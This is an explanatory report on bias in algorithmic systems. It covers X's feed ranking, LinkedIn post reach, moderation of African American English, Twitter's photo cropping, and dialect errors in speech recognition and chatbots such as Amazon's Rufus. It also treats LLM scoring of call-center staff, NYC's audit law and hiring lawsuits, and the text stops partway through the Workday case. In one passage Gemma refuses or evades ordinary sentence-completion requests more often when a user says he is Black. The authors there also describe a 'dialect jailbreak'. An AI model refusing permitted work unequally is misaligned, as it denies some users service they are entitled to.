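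Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. The next summer, a team of academics independent of the company ran their own experiment, which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, described in Nature. They paid American users to keep either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, assigned at random, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. It collected about 268,000 posts from each type of feed:

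| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative political content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal political content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Ranking raised the share of conservative posts by about a sixth and the share of liberal posts by about 3%, though liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds. The direction matches Twitter's finding from 2020, before Musk owned the company, but Twitter's study counted how many people saw politicians' posts, while this one counted the posts in people's feeds.

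Gauthier and colleagues also surveyed the participants' opinions. Participants who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party did not change. Switching the other way had no significant effect on opinions.

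This helps explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election, found no political effect. That study only switched ranking off, which had no effect on X either. On X, people who received the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and would still see those activists' posts if they later returned to the chronological feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also be easier to influence for other reasons. They were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality.

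Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 715 X users about their values and compared their answers with the posts in both of their feeds. The ranked feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them, which makes it harder for a platform to argue that it is only giving people what they want. People often reply to a post because it makes them angry, and the software counts the reply as a sign of interest.

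Changing the weights may not be enough to correct this kind of skew. Li and Gao rebuilt X's ranking system and simulated it with posts from the 2024 US election to see why links to unreliable websites spread. Posts with these links attracted relatively more likes and reposts and fewer replies. New weights hardly narrowed the gap in exposure between unreliable and reliable sources, and sometimes widened it, because enough predicted likes could still make up for missing replies. A rule that held back a post until the software predicted a minimum level of replies and quotes worked much better, with no loss of engagement in the simulation. A similar rule could hurt a group whose posts rarely attract replies, so a platform would have to test for this first.

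*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) randomly assigned volunteers to their normal feed or to one of five alternative ranking methods, four of them designed to reduce polarization. It reported less polarization without a loss of engagement, but results from one period may not hold in another. In the simulations of *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of the months, whereas Gauthier and colleagues had found that people used X more with the ranked feed.

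### Women's posts on LinkedIn

In 2025 many women on LinkedIn said their posts were reaching far fewer people than before. Cindy Gallop, an advocate for women in business, noticed a sudden drop and repeatedly asked LinkedIn whether its algorithm was responsible, according to Business Report (2025). That August, a LinkedIn vice president had written that the company had recently begun using large language models to classify posts and choose who sees them.

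Some women then changed their profiles to look like men's. The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* describes a viral post, "LinkedIn Likes Me Better as a Man", by a woman who had changed her pronouns and reworded her posts. An entrepreneur said changing her pronouns had raised her reach by 244%, and a reporter for the news agency AFP saw thousands more views than in the previous week after changing her settings, Mathrubhumi reported. Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?* mentions claims of up to 700% more views for the same posts.

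These are anecdotes, even when the women called them experiments. Views vary greatly from week to week. If one week in ten brings twice the usual views for reasons unrelated to sex, and 1,000 women change their settings, about 100 will see their views double anyway, and those women are the most likely to post about it. Someone who tries the change after an unusually bad month will probably see an improvement too. Rewording a post adds another possible cause, and a post about pretending to be a man was likely to attract attention that autumn whoever wrote it. Hinchliffe (2025), in Fortune, asked readers to send in their own results, but more stories selected in the same way can't settle the question.

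LinkedIn denied the accusation. Sakshi Jain, its head of responsible AI, wrote that its systems do not use age, race or gender to decide who sees a post, but do use hundreds of other signals, including the author's industry and seniority (quoted in The Independent). The company also said it had tested some of the posts and found that gender and pronouns had not influenced their distribution, according to Briefly's *LinkedIn Denies Gender Bias in Determining Post Reach*.

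This denial is a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment but a weak one to a claim of disparate impact, because industry and seniority can both be proxies for sex. Wording can be too, and it matters more once a language model reads every post. LinkedIn told TechCrunch (*OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?*) that it does use demographic data to test whether posts from different creators "compete on equal footing". It appears not to have published the results, which would be far more informative than its denial.

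Independent researchers could test whether LinkedIn's gender setting affects reach by recruiting several hundred women, having a random half change only that setting, and asking everyone to keep their name, photo, topics and posting times the same. If views rose equally in both halves, the setting made no difference. A second test could change the wording and leave the setting alone. Nobody appears to have published either test. There is even less evidence about race, and no experiment seems to have compared the reach of Black and white users' posts as Twitter did for political parties.

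### Moderation and African American English

A post can also lose readers because moderation software mistakes it for abuse. In 2019, two groups of researchers found that such software made this mistake more often with African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

Developers train moderation classifiers much as they train hiring software, except that the labels come from annotators, who are paid to mark each post as offensive or harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined several widely used collections of labeled tweets and found that annotators had more often marked tweets as toxic if they contained features of African American English. Models trained on these labels reproduced this pattern and were twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive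 Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found evidence of racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections of tweets.

Missing context is a large part of the problem. Friends may greet each other with a word that would be an insult from a stranger, but an annotator who sees only a single tweet can't tell who is talking to whom. An annotator who doesn't speak the dialect may also mistake an ordinary expression for an aggressive one.

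As with hiring software, an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal this, because the same annotators labeled the test posts. Even with perfect labels, an overall error rate could hide it. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts in African American English and 1% of other harmless posts. If one harmless post in 20 is in the dialect, the overall rate is 1.05%, and a developer who looked only at that number would see almost no problem.

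Sap and colleagues then changed the annotators' instructions. One version told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably written in, and another also drew attention to the writer's likely race. Both made annotators significantly less likely to mark tweets in African American English as offensive. This improvement is easy to make because it requires only new labels and retraining, not a new algorithm. However, the new labels were not necessarily right, because annotators may also have become more reluctant to mark real abuse. Checking this would require people who speak the dialect to judge the tweets.

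A platform that moderates with a large language model can put similar instructions and the rest of the conversation in the prompt, which could supply much of the context that the annotators lacked. But these models also learn from human text and ratings, and could pick up the same prejudice. A model that has seen little text in a language has also had less chance to learn which expressions are friendly. If the platform translates posts into English first, the translation may lose the differences that show whether an expression is friendly.

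It is still unclear whether language models in 2025 and 2026 moderated more equally than older classifiers. A fair comparison would test both systems on the same posts, labeled by fluent speakers of each language and dialect, and report how often each system flagged harmless posts from each group. No large platform appears to have published one. X's 2026 code includes a service that looks for spam and rule violations, but the accompanying description contains no error rates by language or dialect.

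### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter's most thorough public test for racial bias examined how its software chose which part of a photo to show in the feed. The software began cropping photos automatically in 2018. Trained on records of people's eye movements, it divided each photo into a grid, predicted how likely people were to look at each point, and placed the crop around the point with the highest score.

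In September 2020, Twitter users posted photos of a white person and a Black person far apart, and found that the cropped preview often showed only the white person. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) reported that the company had tested the cropping software for bias before introducing it and found none. The company had run 200 trials for each pair of groups, each time combining two faces in one image and recording which face the software selected.

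Two hundred trials were too few, because chance alone can easily move the result almost 7 percentage points away from 50%. If the software really chose white faces 54% of the time, a test of that size would miss the preference about four times out of five.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, repeated the test with 10,000 trials for each pair of groups, using photos of celebrities. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) summarized the results:

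| Comparison | Group preferred | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

The gap was largest between white women and Black men, where the software chose the white woman 63.5% of the time. If these were selection rates in hiring, the impact ratio would be 0.85 for Black people compared with white people, which meets the four-fifths rule, and 0.72 for men compared with women, which does not. The results are precise for this collection of photos but less certain for photos in general, because the 10,000 trials reused the same pictures, including only 213 of white women.

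Users had also complained that the software cropped photos of women to show their bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of women and 100 of men and found that no more than three crops in each set missed the head, usually showing something like the number on a sports shirt instead.

The preference for white faces may have come from contrast. Most of the photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. When the researchers scored each photo separately instead of joining two, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They considered the contrast explanation plausible but unproven, and did not think it excused the result.

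Choosing a single point also made small differences in scores matter too much. If one face scores 0.51 and another 0.50, the crop always favors the first. (A narrow win in an ad auction has a similar effect on who sees an advertisement.) Twitter could have picked a point at random, with higher-scoring points more likely, but then the same photo might be cropped differently each time. Averaging the best points could have put the crop on the empty space between two people.

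Yee and colleagues recommended giving users back the choice of how to crop their photos. Twitter began showing standard-sized photos in full in March 2021 and did so for everyone in May, with a preview of how a photo would look once posted. Correcting the cropping algorithm for race and sex alone would not have fixed all of its problems. In August, *Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* (Collier, NBC, 2021) reported that outside researchers had found similar problems for people with white or gray hair, people who wore headscarves and people who used wheelchairs.

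Removing the automatic crop worked better than adjusting it because people could easily do without it. Most photos fit on the screen uncropped, and the person who posts a photo can identify who matters in it better than any model can. There was also no correct crop for a better model to learn. Cropping people out at equal rates across groups would not have helped a user whose friend the software had cut out of a picture.

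Moderation is different because a platform can't let people decide whether their own posts are abusive. It can give them some control over ranking by offering a chronological feed, as X does. But that feed favors whoever posts most often, and people on X who switched to it kept following accounts they had started following while the software chose what they saw.

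## Customer service that works less well for some speakers, from 2020

A company that answers its phones with software cannot drop speech recognition as easily as Twitter could remove its automatic crop, which people managed without. Once speech recognition has turned the caller's words into text, other software uses the text to work out what the caller wants. A chatbot or automated menu responds, and an employee may take over if that fails. Another program may then score the employee from the transcript. If the speech recognition gets the caller's words wrong, every later step works from the wrong text.

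Suppose a caller says "I want to cancel my second order" and the software misses the word "second". The system cancels the wrong order. The caller phones again, waits for an employee and explains the mistake. The employee now has an annoyed customer and a record that appears to show the customer asking for that cancellation. If the transcript of the second call leaves out the employee's apology, the scoring program may also mark the employee down for not apologizing.

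Small differences at the first step can grow. Suppose a request depends on four key words, and the software recognizes each correctly 95% of the time for one group and 90% for another. If the errors are independent, it gets all four words right in 81% of calls from the first group and 66% from the second. A gap of 5 percentage points per word has become one of about 16 points per call. (Real errors tend to cluster in the same calls, which would make the gap smaller.)

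Written chats skip the first step, but a chatbot can still misread an unfamiliar way of writing.

### Speech recognition errors by race

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words spoken

The caller's sentence has seven words and the software left out one, so the word error rate is 1/7, or 0.14.

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems on recordings of Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Mojarad and Tang (2026) report in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* that Koenecke's team found an equally large gap when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain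 this, so the team traced the gap mainly to the systems' acoustic models, which match sounds to words.

An error rate doesn't measure the effort people make to avoid errors. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2021 study in which African Americans described changing how they spoke so that software would recognize their speech. If customers do this on a company's phone line, the company's records will make the service look more equal than it is.

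### What newer systems and more training data have achieved

Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2020, but not reliably for every speaker. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of English accents. The systems consistently performed well on mainstream US English. The gap between mainstream and minority accents did not reliably shrink over time, and error rates for minority accents sometimes rose by as much as 65 percentage points from one generation of systems to the next.

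An upgrade could therefore make a company's service worse for some callers, and the company's usual tests might not reveal the problem. Suppose 95% of callers speak mainstream US English, and the new version cuts their error rate from 0.10 to 0.08. For the other 5%, the rate rises from 0.20 to 0.50. The overall rate still falls, from 0.105 to 0.101. Metzger and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks favor mainstream US English in much the same way.

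One explanation for the gap is a shortage of training data. Mojarad and Tang cite estimates that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in large open text collections, and that common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream English. This shortage can affect speech recognition because many systems use a language model to choose between words that sound alike.

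Training on more data overall has lowered error rates without closing the gap between groups of speakers. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech recognition system on 680,000 hours of audio, but evaluations in 2024 still found uneven results for speakers of African American English. Balancing the data may not be enough either. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which a system trained on equal amounts of each dialect still recognized some dialects better than others.

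### Pronunciation and grammar

To find out what causes the errors, Mojarad and Tang examined one feature of pronunciation and one of grammar in African American English. Speakers may drop the last consonant in a word such as "test", as people also do in other varieties of English, and they may leave out "is" or "are", as in "They walking too fast". The researchers ran 10,036 stretches of speech by 223 people from recorded interviews through five open-source systems.

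The missing verb raised the word error rate more than the dropped consonant did. A dropped consonant mainly affected whether the system got that one word right, and it significantly affected the error rate of the whole utterance in only one of the five systems. When both features occurred together, their effects added up, with no clear sign that one made the other's effect worse.

This is compatible with the 2020 finding that pronunciation was the main problem, because a dropped consonant is only one of many differences in pronunciation. Others, such as vowels and rhythm, can affect every word a person says. The effect of dropped consonants may also be larger than it appeared, because software labeled which consonants the speakers had dropped, and labeling errors tend to hide real differences. The software's labels matched one human annotator's 64% of the time and another's only 41% of the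 time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 60% of the time.

The test included two versions of one system, trained on 250 and 2,500 hours of speech, and a smaller and a larger version of another. In each pair, the version that was larger or trained on more speech made fewer errors overall, but it did not consistently reduce the extra errors from either feature. Mojarad and Tang therefore recommend adding training examples with the specific features that cause errors, though they did not test this. The systems they tested were also small or fairly old, so the results may not hold for the best commercial systems of 2026.

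The word error rate counts harmless and harmful errors equally. If a system turns "They walking too fast" into "They are walking too fast", it adds one word to the original four, so the error rate is 0.25, but a customer service program would probably respond the same way to both. Leaving "second" out of the request to cancel an order gives a lower error rate but a much worse result. A company should also check how often the system does what callers from each group ask.

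### The audit of Amazon's Rufus

Leaving out the word "is" can cause worse problems at the next step. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, a shopping assistant that Amazon made available across the United States in September 2024. Rufus answers questions about products and orders using a language model that can search Amazon's catalog and customer reviews.

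The researchers started with questions that Amazon suggested or shoppers asked. They used a program called Multi-VALUE to rewrite each one in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and kept the standard American version. They then made the questions progressively less formal by removing capital letters and punctuation and adding typos. This produced 720 prompts, which they typed into the Amazon app by hand. They recorded whether Rufus gave a wrong answer and whether it asked for clarification or said it lacked the information.

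Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard English. It also gave significantly more unsure answers to questions in Indian and Singaporean English. Typos made its answers worse, especially in the minority dialects. When a typo turned "OLED TVs" into "Olde TVs", Rufus replied that these were known for their vintage look.

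Most of Rufus's wrong answers about particular products came when the question left out the verb "to be". With questions like "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus went wrong in 25 of 36 cases (69%), searching for other products instead of answering. When the question included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", it went wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6%). The prompts were variations on a small number of questions, so they don't count as 144 separate tests, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

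Rufus may have processed the question as a search, since shoppers often type phrases without a verb into a search box. If so, it would also fail a speaker of standard English who left out a verb in a hurry. This would be closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment, because the software handles everyone's missing verbs the same way but speakers of some dialects leave out the verb more often. Changing the name on the customer's account would not reveal the problem.

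The audit does not show how often real customers get wrong answers, because a program wrote the dialect versions. Harvey and colleagues point out that their results are evidence of bias against text in a dialect, which is not the same as evidence of bias against its speakers. People may also write to a chatbot differently from how they talk. Based on the figures above, a customer who leaves out the verb in one question in five would get wrong answers about 18% of the time. A customer who leaves it out in one question in 20 would get them about 9% of the time, not far above the 6% for questions with the verb.

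The rewriting program also changed prompts more for some dialects than for others. It mainly changes grammar and leaves vocabulary alone. Many of the Chicano English prompts came out identical to the standard ones, so the audit was unlikely to find a gap for that dialect. Some Appalachian prompts changed so much that the researchers discarded them and generated new ones. Native speakers had checked the program's output for all the dialects except Singaporean English. Asking customers to write their own questions would be better, though slower and more expensive.

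Harvey and colleagues also tried an easier way to audit a chatbot. They gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own, and tested this copy automatically. On the same prompts, the copy matched the real Rufus more than 90% of the time in whether it expressed uncertainty. But the copy had no access to Amazon's product pages, so it could not reproduce the audit's most important finding, the failure with missing verbs.

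That failure looks fairly easy to fix, since Amazon could train Rufus on questions that leave out the verb. Rufus was still in beta when the researchers tested it, and Amazon may have changed it since.

### Dialect prejudice in language models

A chatbot that understands a customer's dialect may still be biased against people who use it. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for this kind of bias. They gave each model pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked it to describe the writer. The models associated the African American English tweets with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality.

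The models produced more positive stereotypes when the researchers mentioned African Americans explicitly. The contrast was especially strong in the newer models, which developers had trained with human feedback. This suggests that the training changed the models' explicit statements about race without removing their associations with dialect.

Harvey and colleagues criticize the tweets used in this experiment. Paid online workers had translated the originals into standard English, under instructions to correct punctuation, write out abbreviations and remove emoticons. The workers often made further changes, such as removing swear words they were supposed to keep. In more than 10% of pairs, the original contained more swear words than the translation. A model might therefore rate a writer less favorably because of swearing or informality, regardless of dialect.

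This criticism weakens the result without refuting it, because it does not show how much of the difference came from formality and swearing. In a different experiment, Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 texts in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers to judge the replies. According to Harvey and colleagues, the replies to minority dialects contained more stereotypes and were more demeaning and condescending. This experiment is closer to what a customer would experience than asking a model to guess a stranger's job from a tweet, though the texts were not customer service requests.

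### Customers' names in ChatGPT

Names seem to cause much less trouble than dialect. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the name changes the answer in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). They had six of the company's models answer the opening messages of real chats as if the user had a different name. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the answers. This paired test used about 1.1 million different messages.

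They found no significant difference by sex or race in the quality of answers, such as accuracy or clarity. In a random sample of chats, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of answers. Stereotypes were more common when users asked for a story, and the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a rate above 2% on that task. All the newer models stayed below 1% on every task.

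Eloundou and colleagues adjusted these rates for chance by subtracting the cases that went against a stereotype from those that fitted it. A chatbot might suggest nursing to Mary and medicine to John simply because its answers vary, and do the reverse the next time.

The researchers also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, part of the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and norms. In the models and tasks they tested, reinforcement learning reduced the bias by a factor of about 3 to 12. This is good evidence that developers can reduce this kind of bias.

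The result is less certain for race than for gender. People also rated some of the answers that GPT-4o rated. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.67 for stereotypes about Black people and 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic people. GPT-4o may have missed racial stereotypes that people would have noticed.

The test also changed only the name in each message, so it could not detect worse answers to people who write differently. Post-training might make that problem worse. It often relies on reward models, which score possible answers so that the assistant learns which ones people prefer. Haq and Saldías (2026) cite research in *Dialect vs Demographics* showing that reward models are less accurate on African American English and often give higher scores to the mainstream version.

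### Dialect compared with stated identity

Haq and Saldías tested the effects of a user's stated identity and dialect in the same experiment. They asked two freely available models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user stated no identity and made the request in African American, Singaporean or standard English.

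Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. Qwen never refused. Haq and Saldías report that dialect almost eliminated refusals. They call this a "dialect jailbreak", which implies that the wording got around the model's safety training.

Their counts suggest a simpler explanation. Almost all of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were evasive replies, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt, and only 38 cited a policy. The evasive replies were distributed as follows:

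| Prompt | Evasive replies |
|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 |
| African American English, no stated identity | 116 |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Singaporean English, no stated identity | 16 |

The other 848 came from prompts in which the user said he was white or Singaporean. Gemma was therefore much more likely to give an evasive reply when the user introduced himself. The request in African American English got slightly more evasive replies than the plain request in standard English, and only the Singaporean version got clearly fewer.

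Prompts that stated a Black identity still got worse results than prompts that stated a white one. The two differed by a single word, so that result is solid for this model. The dialect result is weaker because the researchers used only one wording for each dialect. The African American version began with "Yo", and the sentence to complete was always in standard English.

The answers to dialect requests were also slightly more negative in tone and closer to the Wikipedia text. For example, they were more likely to state plainly that a politician had gone to prison. Haq and Saldías treat this as a loss of protection, but a customer who wants a direct answer might prefer it. Their experiment shows that dialect does not always lead to worse treatment, but it tested sentence completion about religion or politics, which is very different from asking about a late delivery.

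### Refunds, waiting times and escalation

These researchers counted misheard words, wrong answers, stereotypes and refusals, but none of them measured whether customers from different groups got refunds equally often, waited equally long or reached an employee when they needed one. They also did not give the same requests to human staff, so their results do not show whether customers would be better off with people. Human staff can also treat customers unequally, as when airline employees replied less often to complaints from Black customers.

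This evidence is too limited to show how much money or time customers lose. A wrong answer from Rufus may waste ten seconds of a shopper's time, while a misheard account number could keep someone from getting a refund. Word error rates and counts of wrong answers don't measure that difference.

A company could test whether its phone system works less well for some callers by recruiting people who speak several varieties of English to call with the same problem, and recording how long each call took and whether it solved the problem. The transfer rate alone is not enough. If the system transfers 30% of one group's calls to an employee and 15% of another's, the first group may be getting worse service from the software or easier access to a person. The company needs the waiting times and results to tell which.

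### AI that scores contact center staff

The last step, scoring the call, affects the employee. Managers have traditionally listened to a small sample of calls, usually less than 5%, and scored each against a list of questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" With a language model, they can score every call against the same list.

Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 language models on 3,000 transcripts of real calls. They work for Observe.AI, which sells software to contact centers. That gave them data that outside researchers rarely see, but their employer has a commercial interest in the subject.

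They changed one detail of a transcript at a time, such as the employee's name, and checked whether the model's yes-or-no verdict changed. Depending on the model, verdicts flipped in 5.4% to 13.0% of pairs. These figures are averages over 13 kinds of change, many of which have nothing to do with protected groups. Some of the individual results, averaged over all 18 models, were:

| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that flipped |
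|---|---|
| Nothing (the same transcript again) | 3.8% |
| Employee's sex, through name and pronouns | 6.8% |
| Employee's ethnicity, through name only | 6.0% |
| Employee's ethnicity, through name and way of speaking | 9.7% |
| Employee's religion, through name only | 6.3% |
| Employee's religion, through name and religious expressions | 9.2% |
| Information about the customer, such as VIP status | 9.6% |
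| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

The first row matters because language models can give different answers to the same question. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues measured this random variation but did not subtract it from the other figures. For Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, 5.4% of verdicts flipped after a change and 1.3% flipped without one, so the change probably caused most of the flips. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 10.9% and 9.0%, so most of the flips were probably random.

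The flip rate also does not show who is at a disadvantage. Suppose a model scores 1,000 calls once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and 68 verdicts flip. The flip rate is 6.8% whether 34 favor each or 60 favor the man and 8 favor the woman. In the first case, the two get the same average score. In the second, the woman fails on 52 more calls than the man. Subtracting flips in one direction from those in the other, as OpenAI did with stereotypes, would distinguish the two cases.

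Flips that cancel out are still unfair to an employee who fails a call by chance, but scoring more calls reduces this problem. If an employee does well on 80% of calls and a manager checks 20 calls, luck alone will typically move the score by about 9 percentage points. With 1,000 calls, the typical change is only about 1 point. Automated scoring could therefore be fairer than a manager's small sample, as long as the model has no consistent bias. If it does, scoring more calls will not help, because the same penalty applies every time.

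As with customers, the way people spoke had more effect than their names. To signal ethnicity or religion more strongly, the researchers added a few words of Spanish or expressions such as "Inshallah" and "God bless". These additions may have changed more than the speaker's apparent identity, since a model could reasonably judge them out of place in a business call. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to discard transcripts whose meaning had changed, and people who checked the remaining ones agreed in at least 98% of cases. That model also had the lowest flip rate in the study, but it may have had an advantage because it was scoring pairs it had already judged equivalent.

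Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. Across eight models, the change in the flip rate ranged from a reduction of 4.2 percentage points to an increase of 0.3 points. A more promising remedy is to withhold information the model doesn't need. Coaching notes caused the most flips, and a model doesn't need a manager's past comments to check whether an employee greeted the customer. The employer can also remove names before scoring, but it can't remove the employee's way of speaking from a transcript.

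## Audit laws and lawsuits, from 2021

When software rejects people or marks them down, they can rarely find out how it treated anyone else. From 2021, some lawmakers tried to solve this by making employers test their hiring tools and publish the results. Rejected applicants also began to sue, which can force a company to hand over records it would otherwise keep private.

### What New York City's Local Law 144 requires

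New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). An employer may use a covered tool for hiring or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates ten business days in advance (*Pramana*, 2026). Fines start at $500 (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026) and can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

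The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's narrow definition, software "substantially assists" only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If recruiters see a score beside each résumé and the employer believes they give both equal weight, the employer can decide that the law does not apply. But those recruiters may seldom open a résumé with a low score.

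*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains what the auditor calculates. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios from the groups' selection rates. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor does this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The published summary includes these rates and ratios, the source of the data and the number of applicants whose group is unknown.

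The median can be a poor substitute for the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves, with averages of 50 and 48 and each with a standard deviation of 10. The overall median is 49, and 54% of the first group and 46% of the second score above it, so the ratio in the audit is 0.85. If the employer interviews only people who score above 65, it selects 6.7% of the first group and 4.5% of the second, a ratio of 0.67.

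Missing data can also change the result. Suppose a tool passes 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.90. It also passes 40 of 200 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 200 were women, the ratio would be 0.73. If all were men, women would have the higher selection rate. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for such missing data, they found that many of the audited tools could be below the four-fifths threshold.

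The audits do not cover age or disability. They also don't test whether a score predicts how well someone will do the job, so an auditor can report equal ratios for a useless tool. The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has met its duties under Local Law 144, although a plaintiff could use that ratio as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

### Who published audits, and who checked

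Student investigators working with Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may have used no covered tool and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

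Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had audits they could find, while more than 98% use software to track applicants. Not all such software contains a tool the law covers, so 98% is too high a benchmark, but the gap is very large. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, replacing it. This makes it hard to tell whether a tool has improved.

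Most of the published results looked good. In the reports Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, though a fifth had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups. Employers with bad results had more reason to stop using the tool or decide the law did not cover it, so the published ratios probably make hiring software look more equal than it is. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an auditing company, also warned about the reliability of the data and the law's choice of measures in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

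In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one potential violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. These potential violations concerned the duties to audit, publish and notify, and do not show that the companies' tools were biased.

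Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department had also done little to look for violations before someone complained. Complaints are a weak way to enforce this law, because an applicant who never got a notice may not know that a tool was used. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### The iTutorGroup settlement

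A lawsuit can examine what an employer did to particular applicants. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hired tutors to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. One applicant noticed after submitting the same application twice with different birth dates and getting an interview offer only for the version with the later date.

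The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000, which went to more than 200 rejected applicants. The alleged rule was a simple age limit that did not require AI, though news reports often called this the EEOC's first case about AI in hiring. The rule's simplicity may explain why Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency has never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI. Because the case was settled, it set no precedent, although *Pramana* presents it as having established that existing discrimination law covers AI hiring tools.

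### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US case is against a software vendor, Workday, whose products many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and his résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 on and that employers rejected him every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

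The speed suggests that software made the decision, but it doesn't show why. A program could have rejected Mobley because of a simple requirement such as a license or location, and employers could have set that requirement themselves. He alleges that he met the stated requirements for the jobs.

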